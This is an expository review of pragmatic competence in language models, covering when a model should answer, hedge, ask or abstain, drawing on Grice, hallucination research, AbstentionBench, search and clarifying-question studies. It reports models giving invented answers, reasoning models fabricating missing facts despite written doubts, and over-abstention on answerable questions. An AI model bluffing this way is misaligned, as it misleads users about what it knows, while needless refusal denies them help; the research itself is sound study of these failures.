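# Pragmatic competence in language models: when to answer, hedge, ask or decline

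## What pragmatic competence means for a language model

Pragmatics is the study of how context affects what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand and produce utterances that fit their context, including what the listener wants and already knows. For a large language model, this ability matters most when it has no reliable answer to a question. It can guess, give a vaguer or more cautious answer, ask what the user meant, or say that it does not know.

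Language models often guess when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month if it knew. On three tries in May 2025, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The words "if you know" made admitting ignorance a good reply, and the model could have given that reply without knowing anything about Kalai.

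Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his three co-authors trace them to two causes. A model trained on large amounts of text learns what a birthday looks like, but it cannot learn a date that the text never mentions. Most tests of language models also give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses. Kalai and his co-authors propose changing how tests score wrong answers and admissions of ignorance.

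### Where the phrase comes from

The last sentence of the 2025 paper goes beyond that remedy to future models with "richer pragmatic competence". The best clue to what this phrase means is a short passage just before it, headed "Beyond IDK" (for "I don't know"). A model can signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. It could also state a probability, but that can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". The paper doesn't take this further, because its analysis covers only the top-level decision of what to say. The phrase therefore seems to cover whatever is left out by a choice between a flat answer and "I don't know".

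The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and opens with a different failure. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and each invented an expansion, where a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context. In the discussion, they describe their sorting of replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple. They would like existing tests to cover "the broader pragmatics of language" as well as linguistic calibration, meaning agreement between the confidence a reply's wording expresses and the chance that the reply is right. The earlier version calls for better models and the revised one for better tests. The difference matters because nobody can tell whether a model has the skill without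 a test that detects it.

Neither text defines "pragmatic competence". Both cite the same two works, a lecture by the philosopher Paul Grice and a recent survey of pragmatics research on language models, so a definition has to come from those.

### Saying less than the question asks for

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The reply is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker has said only that the friend has not gone to prison, but he has implied something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of man to give in to temptation. Grice calls this implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without saying it.

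Listeners can work out implicatures because they take conversation to be a joint effort. Grice's Cooperative Principle asks each speaker to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He spells it out in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more so.
- Quality: try to tell the truth, which means saying nothing you believe false and nothing you lack adequate evidence for.
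- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which covers avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, keeping it brief and putting things in order.

Some of Grice's maxims matter more than others. Grice remarks that people criticize a long-winded man less harshly than one who says what he believes to be false.

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 57 papers, sets out some related ideas. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in a statement or question. For example, "The Queen of England is bald" presupposes that England has exactly one queen. A speech act is what a speaker does in speaking, such as asserting, suggesting or requesting. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but it is usually a request. A hedge is a wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim ("probably") or makes the claim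 less exact ("around").

Grice also lists four ways a speaker can fail to fulfill a maxim, and they apply fairly well to chatbots. A speaker may quietly violate a maxim and so mislead people, as with the three birthdays, which were given without adequate evidence. A speaker may opt out by making it clear that they won't say more, much as a chatbot does when it refuses a topic. A speaker may flout a maxim so blatantly that the hearer looks for a hidden point. Or a speaker may face a clash between maxims, where they can't be as informative as the exchange requires without saying something they lack good evidence for, a conflict that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* also describes. An honest "I don't know" is a response to a clash rather than a way of opting out, since the speaker is willing to help but lacks the knowledge to do so.

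In Grice's example of a clash, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend of his lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague for planning a visit, but the man assumes that the speaker is trying to help, so he looks for a reason for the vagueness. The most likely reason is that the speaker lacked the evidence to name a town. The speaker therefore conveys that he does not know the town, without saying so. The man also learns which part of the country his friend lives in, which he would not have learned from "I don't know".

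In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a bluffing student asked for a date writes "September 30", while a more honest one writes "Sometime in autumn". Autumn has about ninety days, so a student who is sure only of the season and picks a day has roughly a one in ninety chance of being right, while the vaguer reply is right whenever the season is. The bluff misleads the reader about how much the student knows as well as about the date. A reader who sees "September 30" infers that the student has evidence for that day, because a cooperative writer without such evidence would have named only the season.

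A vague answer isn't always best, though, because a good reply depends on what the person asked for. The birthday prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true and perhaps welcome, but an admission that the model didn't know would have fit the request better.

### Four abilities behind one reply

These cases suggest a working definition. A language model that answers questions has pragmatic competence to the extent that it can recognize what a request calls for, judge how reliable its answer is, weigh what is at stake, and choose words that give readers a fair idea of both the answer and how far to trust it.

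Reading the request comes first because the rest depends on it. The birthday prompt includes a condition for answering. The PGGB prompt doesn't, and it is also underspecified because it lacks a detail, such as the field the letters come from, that might settle which answer is right. A clarifying question makes sense for PGGB but would be rather pointless for the birthday, because the user has already said whose birthday it is.

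A model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and her other forecasts are accurate in the same way. But a calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could predict a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be wet. A model needs confidence that is accurate on average and also distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

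How sure a model should be before it answers also depends on the stakes. As the *Nature* article points out, inventing an expansion of an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. Users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, as the article concedes, so the model has to infer this from the situation, much as Grice's traveller and his informant both understand what a holiday plan requires.

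A model can also hold back too much. Abstention means giving no answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by declining in some other way. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research for a general audience, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but avoiding hallucination is a low standard, since a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would meet it and be useless. In Grice's terms, such a model satisfies Quality by abandoning Quantity. The milder form of this fault is over-abstention, which means declining questions the model could have answered correctly.

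Expressing uncertainty is a separate skill from estimating it. A model might estimate its own reliability well and still give a doubtful date without a hedge, or attach "I may be mistaken" to every reply until the phrase carries no information. A hedge works only if it leaves the reader about as doubtful as the answer warrants.

The birthday example does not show which of these abilities failed. DeepSeek-V3 may have failed to register the condition in the prompt. It may have had no usable estimate that its dates were guesses, although an outside observer could take three different dates in three tries as a hint of low confidence. Or it may have registered the condition and had such an estimate, but training had made an answer in the expected format more likely than an admission that it didn't know. Each failure would need a different fix, so it makes sense to keep the four abilities separate.

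### Understanding an utterance and producing one

Grice's holiday example involves both comprehension and production. The traveller has to work out what a vague reply conveys, while the other speaker has to find a reply that conveys the right thing. A language model does both in every exchange, since it reads a question before it writes an answer.

Ma and colleagues refer to a model's ability to "understand and generate" suitable responses, but they do not divide the field into understanding and generation. The tests they list focus more on comprehension than production. Many datasets are multiple choice, and the model picks the correct interpretation of an utterance. Others use natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Production is tested more in reference games, where a speaker describes one item in a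 set so that a listener can pick it out.

The survey groups its material under context, implicature and presupposition, speech acts, discourse, and social pragmatics, but has no heading for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and his co-authors cite it for "richer pragmatic competence", yet it mostly covers a different part of the subject from the one they need. Ma and colleagues complain that tests usually isolate one phenomenon or a few, and that only 11 of the 57 resources include a language other than English. A model could pick the right reading of "Somewhere in the South of France" from four options and still guess 03-07 in reply to the birthday question.

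In theory the two jobs are closely linked. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation, a listener interprets an utterance by considering who would have chosen to say it. Formally, L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s), which means that the listener's probability for a state s after hearing utterance u is proportional to the prior probability of s times the probability that a speaker in state s would say u.

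A simplified version of the holiday case illustrates the formula. Suppose the traveller thinks his informant is equally likely to know the town or only the region. An informant who knows the town may name either, while one who does not may name only the region. A literal listener who hears the region would keep the odds even, since both informants could have named it, but one who hears the town would be certain that the informant knows it. The framework has speakers choose replies in proportion to the probability a literal listener would then give to the truth, so the informed speaker names the town two times in three and the region one time in three. The other speaker always names the region. On hearing "Somewhere in the South of France", the traveller should therefore raise his probability that the informant does not know the town from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4. This inference relies on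 the traveller being right about how speakers choose their replies.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested language models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to present yourself as believing it. The researchers gave each of 200 propositions three endings: an odd one of this kind, a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). They then asked 12 models, eleven open-weight and one proprietary, whether a person saying each sentence was making sense.

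The models did well as listeners. Overall, they accepted the odd sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not raise acceptance. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not vouching for it, acceptance of the odd sentences rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned at length before answering. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose much less.

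The models' judgements as speakers conflicted with their judgements as listeners. The researchers described combinations of fact, evidence and belief, and asked each model what it could say in each case. When the evidence supported a claim but the speaker believed the opposite, the models chose a statement that matched the belief. This violates Grice's maxim of Quality, which requires adequate evidence as well as sincerity. Asked separately who might utter the paradoxical sentence, the same models picked this speaker, for whom they had earlier chosen different words. Longer reasoning made such mismatches more frequent. Some models also mentioned Moore by name in most of their written reasoning, and the share was over 89% for the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

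The experiment concerns an imaginary speaker's options and does not measure how often a model bluffs when answering users. It still gives reason for caution about comprehension tests, because a model can pass one by recalling a textbook rule that does not affect what it then writes.

### Whether a model can assert anything

Some philosophers would object to applying Grice's maxims to language models, because the maxims describe cooperative speakers and a model may not be one. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers must have what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give their partner's conversational goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. He argues that present-day models are incapable of this. He concludes that they also cannot assert, in his technical sense of passing on knowledge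 the way people do when they give their word, because assertion requires the ability to cooperate.

Almotahari argues indirectly that models lack discursive respect. In a joint effort, respect creates a duty to return it. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still printing its reply. Since no duty arises, he infers that the chatbot showed no respect that could create one. He thinks models may still transmit knowledge, perhaps as a reliable clock does, but not by giving their word.

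The reciprocity step is the doubtful one. Almotahari suggests that we owe a model nothing because it cannot suffer the harm that disrespect does to a person. That is a plausible reason to deny it moral standing, but a system without moral standing could still reliably fit its replies to what the user is trying to find out. He would reply that such a system is not cooperating in Grice's sense. That may be right, in which case the disagreement is about which features of human speech to count as essential.

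Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They propose a middle category, "proto-assertion", after considering how assertion first develops.

Leighton offers a more practical reply in *Do LLMs Speak?*, arguing that we can judge a system's part in linguistic practice without first settling what meaning requires. Theories of meaning disagree about whether it requires communicative intentions, causal contact with the world, or a suitable history of biological or designed function. He thinks they still share a common core: taking up what others say, repairing misunderstandings, and correcting errors when challenged. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the system names the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, and the system gives a suitable second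 answer.

Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, adjusting to the norms of language through learned patterns, from norm-responsibility, recognising oneself as bound by those norms and answerable for breaking them. He holds that models have the first but entirely lack the second, so he does not conclude that they are speakers like us. If a user corrects a model about the capital of Australia, it will apologise but may repeat the error in a new conversation.

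Norm-sensitivity is enough for studying when a model should answer and when it should hold back. Researchers can measure whether replies track the evidence, the request and the stakes, and Ma and colleagues likewise assess a model's text without crediting the model with beliefs or intentions. Even if a model cannot make assertions, the problem remains, because users interpret its replies as they would a person's. A user who asks for a birthday "if you know" and gets 03-07 will conclude that the model knows the date.

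## Reading what the question calls for

To read a question well, a model has to infer what the asker wants to know and detect whether anyone could answer the question as worded. Researchers have mostly studied these skills separately. Some test whether models can infer what a speaker implies, and the largest models now come close to people on several of these tests. Others give models questions that have no good direct answer. Models do much worse on these because they tend to answer anyway.

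### Working out what a speaker means

Early tests were mostly multiple choice. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people on seven pragmatic phenomena, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. The largest models were highly accurate, and their errors, like people's, tended towards the literal meaning. They struggled more with remarks that made sense only as a breach of a social expectation. On *PUB* (2024), a set of comprehension tests, models still fell short of people, and their scores varied a lot from task to task.

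Models also pick up on meanings that a sentence suggests but doesn't require. "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests that she detests them for their rudeness. If the children instead "live in La Jolla", the sentence suggests no reason. Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences like these explained Melissa's attitude. GPT-4 and GPT-4o said yes almost only when the causal reading made sense, while the older GPT-3.5 also said yes for sentences that suggested no reason.

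Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, studied when this ability appears in training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally adjust it with pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, a step called preference optimization. To compare the stages, Yu and colleagues built a dataset called ALTPRAG. In one item, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One possible reply is a plain yes with a confession about slacking off, and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what the speaker intends by each and why someone might prefer it to the other.

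GPT-4o drafted 1,298 items with reference explanations. The researchers kept the 650 that all three annotators approved, then doubled the set to 1,300 by swapping the order of the two replies. They tested 22 open models and had GPT-4.1 score each explanation out of ten. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-optimized models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the final version of OLMo-2-7B beat its base model 89.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples alone was less reliable, since the base version of OLMo-2-32B won 56.7% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned version.

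On a subset that people also rated, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.85 with theirs. That is reasonable agreement, but one GPT model wrote the reference explanations and another marked the answers. So part of the gain may come from later training stages teaching models to write in a style that such judges score highly.

The party game Wavelength tests both sides of a conversation. One player sees a hidden number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposite ideas and gives a short clue, and the other player guesses the number. For 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person wrote "early winter", and people who saw this clue guessed 76 on average. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turned the game into 100 problems, with 708 participants and 40 human guesses for each chosen clue.

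As listeners, the best models guessed about as accurately as people, and their average guesses correlated above 0.9 with the human averages. But people's guesses covered a wide range, while the models put most of their probability on a few values. A model can evidently find the most likely reading of a clue and still give it too much probability, which is unhelpful in a chatbot that has to notice when a question is ambiguous.

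Models were weaker as speakers. The researchers improved their clues by applying the Rational Speech Act framework to the speaker's side. The model proposes 32 clues, and each clue u for a target number s receives a weight:

P(u | s) ∝ S₀(u | s) × L₀(s | u)

The reweighting multiplies the probability that the model would offer a clue unaided by the probability that a listener who hears the clue would guess the right number. When the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B first offered "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. After the reweighting, it offered "novella", and the average guess was 49.

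When people guessed from the model's clues, reweighting cut the average error from 15.5 points to 11.9, but clues written by people did better, at 9.0. When Qwen3 32B did the guessing, its reweighted clues had an error of 7.7, lower than the 9.9 for human clues. Testing the model's clues on the model itself therefore overstated how well they worked on people.

### Learning whose hints to trust

An implicature can be wrong, and people learn which speakers' hints they can rely on. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn this too. The models followed written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. For example, "stack two blocks" came straight after a step with blue blocks, so the natural inference was that the new blocks should also be blue.

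One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when this inference would recover it. The other, Literal Lisa, left out details just as often, but the inference was right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had meant, so it could learn the difference between the speakers. Bila and colleagues ran 30 sessions with each of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 4 after every attempt.

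All three models followed complete instructions correctly more than 95% of the time, and they filled the gaps in Pia's incomplete instructions as expected 89% to 98% of the time. Their confidence was lower on Lisa's incomplete instructions than on Pia's, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. Confidence in Lisa's complete instructions did not fall, which suggests that the models treated inferences about what she meant as less reliable, but not what she literally said. Their explanations were less accurate. When asked to compare the speakers, they described Lisa as leaving out more information, although both left out the same amount.

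These experiments cover a good deal of pragmatics, but they rarely require a suitably hedged answer. The task in ALTPRAG is to explain other people's replies. The speaker in Wavelength always knows the number, so a good clue never has to convey doubt. Bila and colleagues measure doubt, but as a rating they request after the task. When a user asks a chatbot a flawed question, the model has to notice the flaw and adjust its reply unprompted.

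### Questions that need something other than a direct answer

A confidence score estimates the chance that an answer is right. It can be high even when the question is flawed, and a low score doesn't show what is wrong. These limits matter because different flaws call for different replies.

Some questions have no known answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who will be president of the United States in 2075. The right reply is that nobody can know. A model that went only by its low confidence might say "I don't know", and the user could conclude that a better-informed source would know. For an unsolved problem with one popular theory, the model's confidence might not even be low.

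Other questions lack a detail. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A model that assumes one reading will sound confident, while one that wavers between them will look ignorant even though it knows both answers. It makes sense to answer by cases here, since both answers fit in a sentence. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, is based on this idea and asks a system to find every plausible answer to an ambiguous question and reword the question to fit each one. Answering by cases works less well for an example in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The model can state the rule, but it has to ask for the dog's weight to give a dose.

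A question can also rest on a false presupposition. "None" is a true but unhelpful answer to "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A better reply corrects the premise and adds what the asker probably wanted to know, that tigers bear live cubs, usually two to four at a time. High confidence that tigers are mammals may not prevent a model from giving a number of eggs, because the question calls for one.

If someone asks whether Rome is nicer than Paris, the answer depends on taste. The model can ask what the person likes, or compare the cities in a few respects without choosing one. Neither answer is correct, so the model has no probability of being right to estimate. A model that has learned the majority's taste may choose the same city every time, and an observer could mistake that consistency for knowledge.

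Facts also change after training. A model asked who holds the marathon world record may have learned the name from hundreds of reliable reports, all written before someone ran faster. Its confidence was justified at the time, but it has no information about the new record. It should look the record up or give the name with the date of its information.

Finally, a user may supply a document that doesn't contain the answer. Suppose someone uploads a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give, and the lease doesn't mention notice. The model should say so before adding anything about what is usual. It may well be confident about the usual figure, but the user asked about this lease. SQuAD 2.0, published in 2018, made this problem a standard test by mixing in questions that the accompanying passage seems to answer but doesn't.

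### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta's AI research lab ran the broadest test of such questions. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention is the right response to at least some items. They also made three new sets from well-known maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. The resulting 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. The table groups the datasets by what is wrong with the questions.

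| Why there is no direct answer | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Known Unknowns; parts of KUQ and CoCoNot |
| A premise is false | FalseQA; (QA)²; parts of KUQ and CoCoNot |
| The facts have changed | FreshQA; part of CoCoNot |
| People disagree | MoralChoice (moral dilemmas); parts of KUQ and CoCoNot |
| The wording is ambiguous | Disambiguate (unclear pronouns); SituatedQA (no place given); part of KUQ |
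| The text supplied lacks the facts | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER (passages and research papers); MediQ (patients); BBQ (stereotypes); ALCUNA (real and invented species); WorldSense (positions of objects); UMWP, GSM8K-Abstain, MMLU-Math-Abstain and GPQA-Abstain (maths and science) |

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They counted a reply as an abstention if it held back a direct answer in any way, whether by admitting ignorance, adding a serious caveat or pointing out a fault in the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it matched the human label for 88% of the replies that people had also labelled. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

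Recall ranged from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all information about the patient removed. Models did fairly well on questions nobody knows the answer to, but were much less reliable on missing details, false premises and matters of opinion. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. The reasoning model o1, for instance, beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general. Llama models abstained about equally well whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters.

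Being better informed didn't reliably help models abstain either. On the maths problems in GSM8K-Abstain, models that answered more questions correctly also abstained more often when they should. On FreshQA, they abstained less often when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues marked a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024, after the models' training. A well-informed model is more likely to give the old answer, and nothing in its training data could show that this particular fact has changed. At best, the model can recognize that it is the kind of fact that changes.

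Reasoning training made models abstain less often, which was the most surprising result. This training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, often by rewarding answers that a program can check. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The models often invented the missing facts and then used them to solve the problem.

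When Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), longer reasoning gave more correct answers, but abstention stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and got worse on UMWP. Results for o1 were mixed. The models also tended to write down doubts while reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway, so the problem was often a failure to act on doubts rather than a failure to raise them.

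The researchers followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its training to locate the cause. Fine-tuning on example answers and preference optimization mostly improved abstention, but abstention on questions with missing context got worse, dropping sharply during fine-tuning. The training examples may have included few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for clear-cut answers teach a model to produce one even when the question doesn't allow it. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model with different rewards.

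The test's judge only decides whether a reply abstains, so a model gets the same credit for asking the dog's weight as for saying "I'm not sure", although asking is far more useful to the owner. The scores therefore show how often models notice a problem and hold back, but very little about whether they choose the right reply. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

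### What happens when models can search

Looking things up helps with facts that have changed, but it is less useful for questions that no web page could settle. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues use the term "over-searching" for continuing to search when searching can't improve the reply. Their test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. For example, they paired a question about a tiger's eggs with one about how many cubs a tiger has.

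Nine models took the test with and without a search tool. With search, correct answers to answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, while correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. Among those eight, search did not reduce correct abstentions on questions that nobody can answer, but it reduced them by around four points each on questions with false premises and questions with missing details.

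Abstention rates varied more by type of question than by whether models could search. Without a search tool, models abstained on 65% of questions with unknown answers and 70% of those with false premises, but on only 28% of those with missing details. With search, the rate for missing details fell to 22%. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a search engine will return pages about the country or the state, but nothing in them will show that the user didn't specify which.

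Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the retrieved documents. When every document pointed towards an answer, six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When every document indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained on 89% or more. Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, because people mostly write about what they know. An unanswerable question can therefore look like one that needs another search.

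To measure the waste, the researchers divided a model's total cost by the number of questions it handled correctly, counting both correct answers and proper abstentions. For each question,

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini without search used 176 units per correct response, and OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which searches extensively, used about 38,900. In a separate test of the ordinary o4-mini, the first search helped a lot and accuracy peaked at about seven searches. Abstention got steadily worse as the search limit rose to 19.

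People use the previous exchange to guess what kind of reply a listener expects. Earlier questions also affect a model's replies, but they can make them worse. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question that followed several answerable ones. After several unanswerable questions, its abstention held steady or improved slightly.

Instructions help somewhat. Telling six search-equipped models that abstention was a valid response raised their rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Each method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by a point or two. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a system prompt, a standing instruction that described when a model should abstain. Both groups of researchers doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness.

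### Stopping when the reasoning shows doubt

If reasoning models write down their doubts and answer anyway, a separate program could detect the doubts and intervene, as Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They gave reasoning models 400 pairs of maths problems, one complete and the other with necessary information removed. By comparing the written reasoning, they found 102 phrases that signal a faulty problem, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details".

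Even good reasoning contains the odd phrase of this kind, so the program needs a threshold. One of the two stopping rules, called Maxwise, uses the density of such phrases. For the first ℓ tokens of a piece of reasoning T,

u(T; ℓ) = (number of doubt phrases so far) / ℓ

The program calculates this density every 250 tokens. To set the threshold, it first runs the model on answerable problems and records the highest density in each. With 99 such problems and a 5% tolerance for false alarms, the threshold is the 95th-lowest peak. If a new answerable problem resembles the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Setting the threshold requires no examples of faulty questions, which is useful because nobody can list all the ways users will phrase them. The other rule, Renewal, measures the gaps between doubt phrases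 and stops when the phrases arrive much faster than usual.

Without Maxwise, the 12 reasoning models in the study rarely abstained. Their average abstention rates were 6.8%, 9.0%, 1.1% and 0.5% on four sets of maths problems with missing or faulty information. Maxwise stopped the reasoning on 49% to 75% of these problems and on only 3% to 6% of the answerable ones. It also cut the number of tokens used on the faulty problems by 41% to 70%.

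The most direct evidence that low confidence does not reliably indicate a faulty question comes from Xie, Wang and colleagues, who also ran Maxwise with two measures of the model's confidence in place of doubt phrases. With a score called DEER, the rule caught between 19% and 62% of faulty problems, but on two of the four sets it also interrupted 17% and 20% of answerable ones. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers was similarly inconsistent. Telling the models to answer only if they were confident barely changed their behaviour on three of the four sets. That result makes sense if a model that has made up a missing number is confident in the calculation that follows.

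Xie, Wang and colleagues point out that their method can only detect doubts that the model writes down. It also misses faulty problems when the reasoning ends before the first check at 250 tokens. When the method does stop the reasoning, the developer still has to decide whether the model should then say "I don't know", explain what is missing, or ask for it.

### When to ask, and how often models do

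A clarifying question is worth asking when the answer depends on a detail the user can probably supply, such as their dog's weight. Nobody can supply a detail that would settle who will be president in 2075. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, naming both capitals takes hardly more effort than asking which Georgia they mean. Asking is more useful when there are many possible answers. PGGB could stand for many things, so asking where the user saw the letters would help more than listing guesses.

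Very few studies count how often models ask questions. Bila and colleagues do so in a second version of their block-building game, called Build What I Mean, in which the model may ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and a question loses 5, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of guessing right is below three in four. The best policy is never to ask about Pia's instructions, because the model can always fill their gaps, and to ask about every gap in Lisa's once she is clearly unreliable.

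None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked Pia an average of 0.25 questions and Lisa none, and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, covering nearly every incomplete instruction, and built 85.6% correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5 and did best, with 89.4%. Gemini and Claude asked at the right moments, nearly always about incomplete instructions, but made little or no distinction between the speakers. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so the penalty does affect how they behave.

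GPT-5.1 had lowered its confidence in Lisa more than the other models did in the first experiment, yet it never asked her anything. Like the reasoning models that wrote down a doubt and answered anyway, it had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

People distinguished between the speakers better than the models did, and in less favourable conditions. In an earlier study with the same instructions, participants could type questions but received no answers. Half of them still asked at least one question, and this group asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The comparison is rough, because typing a question took effort but lost people no points. A block game with a fixed penalty for questions also differs greatly from a chat in which a needless question merely annoys someone. Even so, the models asked both speakers questions about equally often, although there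 was reason to treat the two differently and the models had been given the evidence for it.

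## Estimating whether an answer is likely to be right

Once a model has identified what a question calls for, it needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Models are more likely to get some facts wrong than others, partly because some facts appear less often in the text they learn from.

### Why models get rare facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model, before any further training, gets arbitrary facts wrong. Arbitrary facts are those that follow no pattern a model could learn. The error rate on them is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

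We can use the facts that appear only once in the text to estimate how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays people ask for will be missing from it. The model may get the one-off facts right, and the bound holds even if it memorizes every fact it sees.

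The rest of the proof compares writing answers with judging them. It uses a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model has to tell them apart. For a birthday it has never seen, the model does no better than a coin toss. As Kalai and colleagues explain in their supplement, training gave the model no information about the date, so the right date might as well be picked at random after training ends. They also show that a model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test. Since a coin toss is wrong half the time, the model must get nearly all the unseen birthdays wrong.

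The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

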